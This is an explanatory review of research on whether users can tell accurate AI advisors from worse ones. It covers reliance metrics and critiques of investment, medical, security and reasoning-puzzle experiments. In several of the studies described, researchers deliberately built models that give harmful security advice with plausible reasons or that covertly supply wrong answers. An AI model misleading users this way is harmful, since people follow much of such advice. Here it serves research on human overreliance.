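# Whether users can tell a good AI advisor from a worse one

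## What it would mean to tell a good advisor from a worse one

Conversational AI systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT answer questions in ordinary language, and people now ask them about matters they once took to a doctor, broker or lawyer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 count of more than 700 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone, and most of the messages ask for information or practical guidance. These systems run on large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text how to produce a fitting reply. The accuracy of the replies varies by model and by question, but the tone varies much less, and a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one.

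Suppose two such advisors, A and B, answer the same hundred questions. Both write clear, friendly paragraphs and give reasons, but A is right on 90 of the questions and B on 60. A user who noticed the difference might say so by rating A higher. They might instead show it by taking A's advice more often than B's, or by taking either advisor's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A person can do any of these without the others, so an experiment that measures only one may miss what the user has noticed.

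### The terms and how researchers measure them

*Advisor quality* means how often an advisor's advice is correct, or how much it improves the user's decisions, judged against an outside standard. Investment advice has no ready-made answer key, so Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) had to make one for *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*. Each participant played an investor described in a short written profile, discussed four stocks with a language model, and then ranked the stocks by how much they would want to invest in each. A financial expert had already scored the same stocks against the investor's three preferences. The closer a participant's ranking was to the expert's, the better the advisor scored. Spearman's rho, which measures this closeness, is 1 when two rankings match, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. With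 four stocks and no ties, swapping two neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.8. The measure reflects the user as well as the advisor, since a participant who misreads sound advice will also produce a poor ranking.

*Perceived quality* is how users rate an advisor on scales such as trust, usefulness and satisfaction. In the investment study, each participant tried two versions of the advisor and used a 7-point scale to rate both on seven statements, such as "The advisor gave me good suggestions". Takayanagi and colleagues could then check whether the version that led to better rankings also received better ratings.

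*Trust* is an attitude, the user's stated willingness to depend on an advisor. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes it as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Many questionnaires measure trust, but most concern technology in general. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, built one to measure trust in a single piece of AI health advice. It has five trust items ("I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice") and five distrust items ("I think following the AI's advice could pose health risks"), each rated from 1 to 5. To validate it, the researchers gave each of 385 people in the UK one of 27 patient scenarios. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment within days and self-care, read advice written by an OpenAI model, chose again, and filled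 in the scale.

Average scores on the trust items were between 3.55 and 3.78, which leaves limited room for higher scores. A high score is neither good nor bad in itself, because the questionnaire doesn't account for whether the advice was right. To find out whether people notice bad health advice, researchers have to compare ratings given after good advice with ratings given after bad advice.

*Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on advice or changing an answer to match it. Kopka and colleagues could observe it only in the 146 participants whose first choice differed from the advice, since the others had nothing to change. Among them, trust scores correlated with switching at 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.49), compared with 0.24 for an older questionnaire about automated systems in general. Trust scores therefore accounted for about 12% of the variation in who switched (0.35 squared),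 so even a purpose-built trust scale is a weak substitute for watching what people do. One reason for the gap is that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it much, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance.

*Overreliance* means following wrong advice when the user could have done better without it. Many studies leave out the last condition and count every case in which someone accepts wrong advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to that count in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. Suppose a user takes all of A's advice and is therefore wrong ten times. If the user knew less than A and could not have spotted the ten errors, taking all the advice was the best available policy, yet the count shows ten instances of overreliance.

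Guo and colleagues instead define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. They call this overreliance only when the probability is higher than it would be for an ideal reasoner with the same information. A person can also follow the AI exactly as often as the ideal reasoner does but on the wrong occasions, and Guo and colleagues count the resulting loss separately.

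### Answer, advice, answer again

The health study followed a procedure that psychologists call the judge-advisor system. A participant (the judge) answers a question, receives advice, and answers again. The change between the two answers shows what the advice did. When the answers are numbers, researchers express the change as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

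If someone guesses that two cities are 400 km apart, hears "500" from the advisor and settles on 430, they have given the advice a weight of 0.3.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. So people discount a source described as poor, although by less than one might expect. The experimenters supplied these descriptions, but a user of a chat system seldom gets one and has to judge quality from the advice.

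Most of the early advisors in this line of research were human, or participants believed they were. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes the extension of this research to AI aids and treats the size of the shift in participants' answers as a behavioural measure of trust, which here means the same thing as reliance. In the study by Jones and colleagues, participants answered two-option questions, discussed some of them with a language model for up to five minutes each, and then answered again.

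The first answer lets an experimenter tell whether a user who agrees with the advisor changed their mind because of the advice or already held that view. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 collected a first answer.

### Telling answers apart and telling advisors apart

The evidence on users concerns two abilities that are easy to run together. *Telling answers apart* means following correct advice more often than incorrect advice from the same source. Its size is a difference between two rates:

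D = P(follow | advice right) − P(follow | advice wrong)

D is 1 for a user who follows all the right advice and none of the wrong advice, and 0 for a user who is equally likely to follow either.

*Telling advisors apart* means trusting or following a more accurate advisor more than a less accurate one. Researchers measure it either in what users say or in what they do:

difference in rating = mean rating of A − mean rating of B

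difference in following = P(follow | A) − P(follow | B)

The hundred questions from the beginning show how the two abilities affect results. If each question has two options, rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer. An indiscriminate user follows 80% of all advice, right or wrong, from either advisor. With A, which is right on 90 questions, this user gets 72 right by following advice (80% of 90) and 2 by rejecting it (20% of 10), for a total of 74. With B, which is right on 60, the total is 48 + 8 = 56. A selective user follows 90% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice, and so gets 81 + 5 = 86 right with A and 54 + 20 = 74 with B.

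| User | D | Follows A | Follows B | Score with A | Score with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate (80% of all advice) | 0 | 80 | 80 | 74 | 56 |
| Selective (90% of right, 50% of wrong) | 0.4 | 86 | 74 | 86 | 74 |
| Follows everything | 0 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 60 |

The selective user does as well with the poor advisor as the indiscriminate user does with the good one. Selectivity adds 12 points with A and 18 with B, because B makes more errors for the user to catch. But the last row shows that critical judgment doesn't always help. With A, the selective user rejects nine pieces of right advice to catch five wrong ones, and ends up four points below someone who never questions anything. With B, the selective user comes out ahead, rejecting six pieces of right advice and catching twenty wrong ones.

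The table also shows that people can follow more advice, or even become more accurate, without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the indiscriminate user starts to follow all of A's advice, the score rises from 74 to 90 while D stays at 0. Something similar can happen in experiments. In one reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised the share of appropriate responses by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on following did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, and the paper cautions against reading the gain as better discrimination.

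A user can follow one advisor more often than another without having formed an opinion of either. In the columns for following, the selective user follows A on 86 questions and B on 74. The user applied the same two rates to both advisors, but B offered less right advice to follow. When the rates stay the same, the difference in following equals D times the difference in accuracy, here 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. To find out whether people have formed a view of the advisor, an experimenter has to hold the correctness of the advice constant while varying the advisor's past accuracy. Jones and colleagues come close to this. They vary how often the advisor is right in four opening conversations, then measure reliance in a fifth and compare true with false advice there.

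In the opposite case, a user correctly concludes that B is the worse advisor and so follows all of A's advice but only 60% of B's, picked at random. This user tells the advisors apart but has a D of 0 with each. The score with B is 36 + 16 = 52, lower than the 60 from following everything, because B is right more often than not. Knowing that an advisor is poor helps someone who can go to a better one or who has a better answer of their own, but it does little for someone who has only B and can't tell which of its answers are wrong.

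A user's own knowledge can inflate D. Suppose a user gets 70% of the questions right unaided and ignores the advisor completely. If the advisor's errors are unrelated to the user's, the user's final answers will match 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice, so D will appear to be 0.4 even though the advice had no effect. The usual remedy is to count only the questions on which the user's first answer and the advice disagreed. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives two measures of this kind. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people corrected after right advice, and relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that they kept after wrong advice. On two-option questions, D calculated over the disagreements is the sum of these two measures minus 1.

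In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks that ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfake videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong. D is therefore 0.34 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.14, which is above zero but far from 1. These systems gave only a label or a probability, so the figure may not apply to an advisor that can argue its case.

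Berger and colleagues also separate the ability to discriminate from the general willingness to take advice, with tools from signal detection theory, the mathematics of picking out a signal from noise. If H is the rate of following right advice, F the rate of following wrong advice, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

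Here d′ measures discrimination and c measures reluctance, with c positive for people who tend to reject advice. Rates of 0.34 and 0.20 give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. The people in these datasets could tell right advice from wrong slightly, but they were reluctant to accept either. Their reluctance hurt their accuracy a good deal, since the AI was right in 77% of all cases.

### Three views

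Researchers who have looked for these abilities in users of AI advice have reached different conclusions. The most pessimistic view is that users lack the knowledge to judge the advice, so they rate and trust a worse advisor about as much as a better one. A second view is that users can partly tell the difference, because they follow right advice somewhat more often than wrong advice, but they still miss most of the errors. A third view is that people learn to tell a good advisor from a bad one only when they get *ground-truth feedback*, meaning that they see the correct answer after deciding and can check the advice against it.

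## The view that users cannot tell: experiments with investment, medical and security advice

People who can't check advice have little to judge it by except how it sounds. Andrew Lo, a finance professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warns on a page from the university's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that language models convey good and bad financial advice "with the same pleasant and convincing affect". Users who can judge only by manner should rate good and bad advisors about equally. Experiments with investment, medical and security advice have each produced results of this kind, although the numbers are more mixed than the headlines.

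### The investment study

Takayanagi and colleagues make the claim most bluntly. They write that their participants "trust the worse agent just as much as the better one", and on a conference poster they shorten this to "Users cannot distinguish between good and bad advice".

The researchers recruited 64 students with an interest in investing and kept 60 after removing invalid data, 29 in a study of personalised advice and 31 in a study of the advisor's personality. Every advisor ran on Llama-3.1 8B, a Meta language model that was small even for late 2024, when the sessions took place.

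Participants played one of three investors: one looking for growth, one for steady income and one willing to take risks. The income investor, Jason Matthews, was a cautious planner who wanted regular dividends from companies that could withstand a downturn. The expert's answer key for him ranked Coca-Cola first because it met all three of his preferences, followed by Walmart (two), JPMorgan Chase (one) and Amazon (none).

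Each session began with an interview in which the participant, playing Jason, told the advisor what he wanted. The interview took a median of about five minutes, and the model then wrote a summary of Jason's preferences. Next, the participant and the advisor discussed each stock in a separate conversation, averaging 18 turns. In the personalisation study, one version of the advisor could see the summary during these conversations and the other (the baseline) could not. In the personality study, both versions could see it, but one had instructions to be extroverted and the other to be conscientious. Participants used the two versions in random order and drew an investor profile again for the second.

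The interviews often went wrong. On average, the models captured 70% of the investors' preferences, while a human expert who conducted the same interviews captured 85%. For the risk-taking investor, the models captured only 53%, close to the 50% that guessing would give. Some participants mixed up growth stocks and value stocks, and the model sometimes overrode what the investor had told it.

If a personalised advisor's summary of an investor's preferences is wrong, it will tailor its advice to preferences the investor does not have. The table therefore gives the average rank correlation with the expert for everyone, then separately for interviews that captured more than half of the investor's preferences and for those that did not.

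| Advisor | Everyone | Interview succeeded | Interview failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.110 | – | – |
| Personalised | 0.310 | 0.481 | −0.228 |
| Personalised, extroverted | 0.122 | 0.243 | −0.286 |
| Personalised, conscientious | 0.26 | 0.365 | −0.025 |

With the baseline, participants ranked the stocks barely better than chance. Their rankings were better with personalised advice if the advisor had understood the investor. If it had not, their rankings correlated negatively with how well the stocks suited the investor, so they tended to prefer the stocks that suited the investor least. Takayanagi and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely heavily on the advisor when a subject is unfamiliar, and will follow its advice even when it leads to poor decisions.

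The ratings changed much less. Each p-value below is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if people really rated both versions the same.

| Rating (1 to 7) | Baseline | Personalised | p | Conscientious | Extroverted | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understands my needs | 5.759 | 5.724 | 0.838 | 5.500 | 5.500 | 0.663 |
| Emotional trust | 5.103 | 5.241 | 0.446 | 5.038 | 5.154 | 0.600 |
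| Trust in competence | 5.690 | 5.690 | 0.817 | 5.962 | 6.077 | 0.538 |
| Intention to use | 5.310 | 5.483 | 0.505 | 4.885 | 5.462 | 0.005 |
| Usefulness | 5.241 | 5.517 | 0.183 | 5.423 | 5.538 | 0.425 |
| Satisfaction | 5.345 | 5.690 | 0.116 | 5.269 | 5.577 | 0.179 |
| Provides the knowledge needed | 5.517 | 5.966 | 0.026 | 5.692 | 5.654 | 0.953 |

Participants thought the personalised advisor provided more of the financial knowledge they needed (p = 0.026), but their ratings of the two versions did not differ significantly on the other six statements. In the personality study, participants were more willing to use the extroverted advisor (p = 0.005), even though its users' rankings agreed less with the expert's. Among people whose interviews succeeded with both personalities, the extroverted advisor also scored higher on emotional trust (5.235 against 4.706, p = 0.034).

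Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that non-expert users lack the skills to judge the advice, so nothing protects them when the model makes a mistake.

### Do similar ratings show that users can't tell?

This conclusion needs two facts: one advisor gave worse help, and users rated the two alike. The study doesn't establish either of them firmly.

The quality of the help was measured by rank correlations over only four stocks, which vary widely by chance. Someone who ranks four stocks at random will average 0 in the long run, with a standard deviation of 0.58 (one divided by the square root of three). If participants' scores varied about that much, the average over 29 people would have a standard error of roughly 0.11, and the difference between two such averages would have one of roughly 0.15. The gap between baseline and personalised advice, 0.20, would then be 1.3 standard errors, and the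 gap between the two personalities, 0.14, would be less than one. Gaps of this size often arise by chance, and the published table marks neither as significant.

The table does mark the gap between 0.481 and 0.110, but the two groups differ in more than the advice they received. The 0.481 comes only from participants whose interviews succeeded, while the 0.110 comes from everyone who used the baseline. A participant who knows what a value stock is will probably give a clearer interview and also rank the stocks better, with or without personalised advice. Failed interviews were also much more common for the risk-taking investor, who had a different set of stocks to rank. The personalised advisor may well have been better when the interview succeeded, but 0.371 probably overstates the difference. The −0.228 comes from only seven or eight people.

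A test that finds no significant difference in ratings doesn't show that there is none, because a small sample can easily miss a real one. Satisfaction was 0.345 of a point higher with the personalised advisor, with a p-value of 0.116. That implies a 95% confidence interval for the true difference of about −0.1 to 0.8, although this is approximate because the p-value comes from a test on ranks. Users may therefore have noticed no difference, or they may have liked the better advisor more, by as much as 0.8 of a point.

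*Statistical power* is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size. Takayanagi and colleagues report that a power analysis found they needed 29 participants, but they don't say what size of difference it assumed. With 29 people, a paired test reaches the customary 80% power only for differences of at least half a standard deviation, or about 0.6 points if the p-values are a fair guide to how much people varied. It would often miss smaller differences. The personality study had even less power. It kept 31 people, but the printed averages fit only 26, because ratings are whole numbers and 5.038 is 131 divided by 26, while no whole number divided by 31 gives that figure.

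Among the 21 participants whose interviews with the personalised advisor had succeeded, that advisor received the higher average on all seven statements, by between 0.05 and 0.43 of a point. The seven ratings may reflect one slightly better impression rather than seven separate pieces of evidence, because people who like an advisor tend to like most things about it. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), an experiment on how people evaluate financial advice, reports that overall perceived quality was the strongest correlate of trust, and trust the strongest correlate of intended reliance, with coefficients of about 0.6 in both cases.

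The published averages allow a more direct check. Subtracting the successful cases from the full sample leaves the eight people whom the personalised advisor had misunderstood. On average, they rated its usefulness at 4.75, compared with 5.81 among the 21 people it had understood, and its understanding of their needs at 5.25, compared with 5.9. Eight people are too few to settle the question, and they also rated the baseline's usefulness slightly lower (4.88 against 5.38). But the worst advice received the lowest ratings, which is hard to reconcile with the view that users cannot tell at all.

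Doubts about small samples also apply to the significant results. The study ran 28 tests, covering seven ratings in two comparisons, once for everyone and once for the successful interviews. If no true differences existed, one or two tests would still be likely to give p-values below 0.05, and four did. A common correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. For the seven ratings in one comparison, the threshold becomes 0.007, which the preference for using the extroverted advisor meets (p = 0.005) but the result on financial knowledge does not (p = 0.026). For all 28 tests, the threshold is 0.0018, and none of the results meet it.

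An *equivalence test* would address the claim more directly. The researcher decides beforehand how large a difference would matter, say half a point on the 7-point scale, and then checks whether the data rule out a larger one in either direction. The two advisors count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.5 and 0.5. By the same rough arithmetic as before, the interval is about −0.2 to 0.4 for emotional trust, which would pass, and about 0 to 0.7 for satisfaction, which would fail. So the data better support the claim that people trusted the two versions about equally than the claim that they couldn't tell them apart at all. If the advisors truly got the same ratings, a study would need about 40 people to have a good chance of confirming equivalence to within half a point, and about 165 to confirm it to within a quarter of a point.

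Another problem with the personality study is that its instructions made the two advisors opposites on all of the Big Five personality traits. The extroverted advisor was high in extroversion, agreeableness and openness, and low in conscientiousness and neuroticism, while the "conscientious" advisor was the reverse. A preference for the more agreeable and less neurotic advisor is hardly surprising. Takayanagi and colleagues also analysed the advisors' positive and uncertain wording. A difference in tone could explain the preference, but this design can't confirm it, because the personality instructions may also have changed the content. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) describes a control that would help. Its researchers wrote the same facts, calculations and recommendation in three styles, so that style could vary while quality stayed the same.

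The poster claims more than its data support on this point. It states that trust depends on personality and not on accuracy, and that people were 11.88% more likely to use the extroverted advisor. That percentage comes from the ratio of two average ratings (5.462 to 4.885) and doesn't measure a change in anyone's likelihood of using the advisor. The poster also reports a 5.88% gain in satisfaction, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.179).

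Finally, participants were judging advice for somebody else. When they rated the statement "The advisor understands my needs", the needs were those of Jason Matthews or another invented investor. Real investors know their own circumstances better than a student knows a character's, and might notice sooner when an advisor has misunderstood them. They also have money to lose. But many would understand growth and value stocks no better than these participants did, and the participants had four long conversations with each advisor to form a view.

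The evidence supports a narrower claim than the poster's slogan, but it is still worrying. Users of the baseline advisor ranked the stocks almost at random, but gave it between 5.1 and 5.8 out of 7 on every statement. The eight people whose personalised advisor had misread them still averaged 5.0 for emotional trust and 5.4 for satisfaction. A developer who looked only at these scores would conclude that users in every group were satisfied. The clearest preference in the study was for an advisor that showed no sign of helping people make better decisions.

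### The medical study

The outcome of investment advice takes years to emerge, and even the expert's ranking is a matter of judgment. Medical questions should offer a firmer standard. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments, each with 100 people without medical training, who judged short answers to health questions. *NEJM AI* published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

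The researchers took 150 questions, with doctors' replies, from HealthTap, an online service where registered physicians answer the public. They had GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, answer the same questions. Its answers averaged about 40 words. Four physicians rated each AI answer as accurate (3 points), possibly accurate (2) or inaccurate (1). The 56% of answers that scored at least 10 of the 12 possible points counted as high-accuracy, and the other 44% as low-accuracy. The researchers chose 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy ones and 30 doctors' answers for the experiments, and showed each participant ten at random.

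In the first experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right for 50% of the doctors' answers, 53% of the high-accuracy AI answers and 50% of the low-accuracy ones, about what chance would give. Their confidence was near 4 on a 5-point scale whether they guessed correctly or not. This is the basis for the often repeated finding that people can't distinguish AI advice from a doctor's. But the experiment tested only whether people could identify the author, and someone who can't do that may still notice that an answer is wrong.

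In the second experiment, 96 people said whether each answer was valid and rated it on several 5-point scales, without knowing its source.

| Judgment | Doctor | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | p, high against low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the answer | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 | 0.39 |
| Valid (share saying yes) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 | 0.16 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 | 0.18 |
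| Would search for more information | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 | – |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 | – |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 | – |

The last three rows have no p-value comparing high and low accuracy because the overall tests across all three kinds of answer showed no significant difference (p = 0.10, 0.094 and 0.26).

Shekar and colleagues emphasise that low-accuracy AI answers did about as well as the doctors' answers, and that people said they would follow them. The comparison between the two kinds of AI answer is better evidence of whether users notice quality, because the same model wrote both. Participants favoured the high-accuracy answers on every measure. They called more of them valid, trusted them more, and felt less need to look further. They rejected 13% of the low-accuracy answers as invalid and only 5% of the high-accuracy ones. None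 of these differences is significant, but the experiment had just 30 answers of each kind, and answers within a group differ from one another. The experiment needed more answers, since adding participants would not have fixed this.

The third experiment partly replicated this small preference for the better answers in a new group of 100 people. They rated the answers after reading that they came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with AI assistance. Under all three labels, participants called 95% or 96% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, compared with 86% to 90% of the low-accuracy ones. Ratings of trustworthiness and of willingness to follow the advice were also higher for the high-accuracy answers under every label. However, the published tables include statistical tests only for the effect of the labels, not for this gap. Both experiments also used answers from the same collection,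 so a few unusual answers could have produced both results.

The doctor label raised the trustworthiness rating of high-accuracy AI answers to 4.55, compared with 4.10 when participants believed that an AI had written them. For low-accuracy answers the ratings were 4.09 and 3.93, which is not a significant difference. If participants had just deferred to the word "doctor", they would have raised their ratings of both kinds of answer by a similar amount. Shekar and colleagues suggest that a trusted source and an accurate answer reinforce each other, although the result could also be another chance difference among many ratings.

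The accuracy grouping is also open to doubt. "Possibly accurate" covered information that was debatable or depended on the patient's situation. Three such marks and one "accurate" come to 9 points, so an answer could be placed in the low-accuracy group without any physician calling it wrong. Participants who trusted such an answer weren't necessarily making a mistake.

The physicians also knew that they were marking AI answers, which seems to have made them stricter. In an additional test, three of them gave AI answers an average of 7.0 out of 9 for accuracy and doctors' answers 8.1. Six other physicians, who did not know the source, gave averages of 8.1 and 8.2. If the physicians placed some sound answers in the low-accuracy group because they were suspicious of AI, the groups differed less in quality than their labels imply, and participants had less of a difference to notice.

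The comparison with doctors is weak evidence too. Hedrih (2025), in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, points out that the doctors were volunteering answers on a forum and probably weren't trying to write the best answers they could. Some of their replies contain typing errors and abrupt notes. When someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema (air trapped under the skin), the doctor replied "No", explained that a collapsed lung usually causes it, and described how a tube drains the air. GPT-3 replied in one smooth sentence that the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. Participants generally found the AI answers easier to understand, and that alone could have raised their other ratings of those answers.

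Participants were also answering hypothetically. None of them had the condition in question, and the questionnaire asked them to imagine that they were asking their own doctor. That framing may have made every answer seem safer to follow.

Later accounts tend to drop these qualifications. Kopka and colleagues, in a paper on measuring trust in health advice, write that the MIT study found patients often trusting AI recommendations over those of clinicians, even when the AI was demonstrably incorrect. The participants were not patients, and they did not rate the low-accuracy AI answers as significantly more trustworthy than the doctors' answers (4.06 against 3.85, p = 0.16). The results support the milder claim that people without medical training rated GPT-3's weaker answers only slightly below its better ones, and accepted most of both. Shekar and colleagues expect this to carry over to newer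 models, which can also make confident errors. But newer models write longer answers and make fewer mistakes, and this experiment can't show whether their remaining mistakes are easier or harder to notice.

### The security study

A smaller experiment looked at what people do when an advisor that has helped them starts giving bad advice. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, told 15 people that they were testing a chatbot for computer security. Participants imagined that a new employer had sent them a laptop, and they used the chatbot to help them set it up, working on a simulated Windows machine. Their five tasks were choosing a password, configuring the firewall, installing antivirus software, deciding whether to encrypt the drive, and setting the screen lock.

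For the first three tasks, the chatbot ran on a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 that the researchers had trained to give sound advice. For the last two, they secretly switched to a version trained to give harmful advice with plausible reasons. For instance, it recommended passwords of three or four characters on the grounds that modern practice no longer required long ones, and advised running several antivirus programs at once so that one could catch what another missed. The order of the tasks varied, so each task came with good advice for some participants and bad advice for others.

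Eight people followed all of the bad advice they received, four followed some of it and three followed none. Lit and colleagues also report that participants completed 16 of the 30 bad-advice tasks in the way the chatbot recommended. These counts don't match, since eight people with two tasks each would account for all 16, leaving none for the four who followed some of the advice. Perhaps the count of 16 excludes tasks that people abandoned with the harmful setting in place. By either count, participants followed the bad advice in at least half of the tasks.

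Yet the share of trusting responses fell from 81% to 39% after the switch. Participants trusted the good chatbot in 34 cases and distrusted it in 8, but trusted the bad one in only 11 and distrusted it in 17. If they had been unable to tell the difference, the share should have stayed about the same.

How far trust fell depended on the subject. With the bad chatbot, only one participant in six trusted the advice about screen locks, and one in five the advice about encryption. Most people can see why a computer full of customer records shouldn't stay unlocked, even if they know nothing else about security. Four of six trusted the bad advice about antivirus software. Running a second antivirus program sounds sensible to someone who doesn't know that such programs can interfere with each other.

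The supposedly good chatbot made some mistakes, which provided an unplanned test of whether users could spot bad advice. It sometimes suggested leaving the screen unlocked for half an hour or more. Ordinary knowledge is enough to recognise this as a mistake, and five of the eight participants with a classified response distrusted the chatbot's advice on that task. It also told some people that they could use two antivirus programs if one ran only manual scans. Recognising that mistake requires technical knowledge, and none of them questioned the advice.

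Some participants judged the chatbot by things they could check, such as whether a button was where it said it would be. One man's trust rose from 2 to 3 out of 5 after the bad chatbot told him to disable the screen lock, apparently because its directions to the settings panel were correct. He said he would not have disabled the lock. Accurate directions can make users trust the advice that comes with them, as can a confident or friendly manner.

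Bad advice always came last and no comparison group kept the good chatbot throughout, so growing fatigue or wariness might account for part of the fall in trust. When someone chose the middle of the 5-point scale, the researchers classified the response as trust or distrust using the person's comments, chat logs and actions. Some of the agreement between trust and behaviour therefore comes from this classification, which makes the cases in which people distrusted the advice but still followed it more striking.

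Those cases may reflect a lack of alternatives more than a lack of judgment. Participants had no internet access, and their instructions were to finish each task based on the chatbot's advice. One woman complained that the chatbot gave no good reason for its password advice, then made a password from the names of a person and a pet. Another, who had never configured a firewall, followed the chatbot's instructions step by step but reported "little confidence in their correctness".

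## The view that users can tell in part

People who follow bad advice have sometimes noticed that something is wrong with it. In the security experiment, trust in the chatbot fell once its advice turned harmful, and the readers in Shekar and colleagues' medical study rejected slightly more of the weaker answers than of the better ones. Researchers who hold the second view expect results like these because they think users notice some of the difference between right and wrong advice. They ask how much users notice.

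### Errors in health advice

The clearest sign that ordinary users notice errors comes from *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), a survey of 115 adults, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland. Participants saw 15 short exchanges between a user and a medical chatbot, three on each of five problems: chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn, and a high fever in a child. For each problem, the chatbot gave two accurate answers and one inaccurate one. Participants used 7-point scales to rate whether the advice was accurate, whether the chatbot sounded confident, whether they would follow the advice, and whether they would seek a second opinion.

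Accuracy had the strongest effect on trust. Trust ratings were 2.0 points lower for inaccurate advice (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 2.1), while age, gender, health literacy and earlier use of medical chatbots made no significant difference. The paper doesn't specify which of the four statements measured trust, but willingness to follow the advice differed similarly, averaging 5.1 for the accurate answers and 3.1 for the inaccurate ones.

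That confidence interval is too narrow because the statistical model ignores variation among the answers. It accounts for how other people might respond to the same 15 answers, but not to different ones. Treating the answers as the sample gives an interval of roughly 1.4 to 2.7 for the gap in willingness to follow, which is still a large effect. The wrong answer also scored lowest of the three for all five problems, which would happen by chance about once in 243 times.

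Some of the errors still got past many people:

| Problem | Tone of the wrong answer | Thought it accurate | Thought it inaccurate | Would follow it (1 to 7) | Would follow the two right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | Confident | 11% | 77% | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| Child with fever | Confident | 17% | 71% | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Rash | Confident | 22% | 58% | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| Chest pain | Tentative | 27% | 42% | 3.8 | 5.4 |
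| Headache with disturbed vision | Tentative | 36% | 42% | 3.7 | 5.1 |

The false heartburn answer said that heartburn is never dangerous and told the user to ignore it. The headache answer suggested that the cause was probably eye strain or dehydration and recommended rest and water, which would be reasonable for many headaches. Denecke and Gabarron suggest that people catch errors more easily when the problem, such as chest pain, is widely known to be dangerous. Their figures don't fit this well, since 58% of participants failed to reject the wrong advice about chest pain, while most rejected the wrong advice about heartburn. How extreme the error is may matter more.

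The table also casts doubt on the study's conclusion that tone had little influence. Testing every combination of accuracy, tone and disclaimers would have taken eight answers for each problem, and the study had three. The two errors that participants most often missed were the only two worded tentatively. People may find it harder to reject a mistake hedged with "probably" than one stated flatly. But the tentative errors concerned different problems from the three confident ones, so the study can't separate the effect of tone from that of topic.

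Disclaimers had mixed results. Among the seven answers with a disclaimer, the share of people who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50%, after an accurate answer about a rash, to 89%, after a false answer about heartburn. The share was about 88% after each of two wrong answers without a disclaimer, one on chest pain and one on the rash. So people seem to have responded more to the advice than to the warning, although the wording of the disclaimers varied and only one wrong answer had a disclaimer.

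Denecke and Gabarron had an AI tool write the exchanges, and they labelled the answers accurate or inaccurate without having a clinician check them. All the wrong answers they quote understate how serious a symptom is. A participant could therefore have done well by distrusting any reassurance and accepting any advice to see a doctor. This rule is sensible, but following it takes little medical judgment and wouldn't catch an advisor that raised false alarms.

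### One result that supports both camps

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, observed how people behaved when an AI assistant gave them wrong answers, whereas the survey asked people what they would do. Shaw and Nave were looking for "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

Their participants solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the solver has to find the price of the ball. Ten cents comes to mind first, but the right answer is five. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a version of ChatGPT inside the survey. Hidden instructions made the assistant randomly give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with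 a short explanation.

People with access to the assistant consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its faulty ones:

D = 0.927 − 0.798 = 0.129

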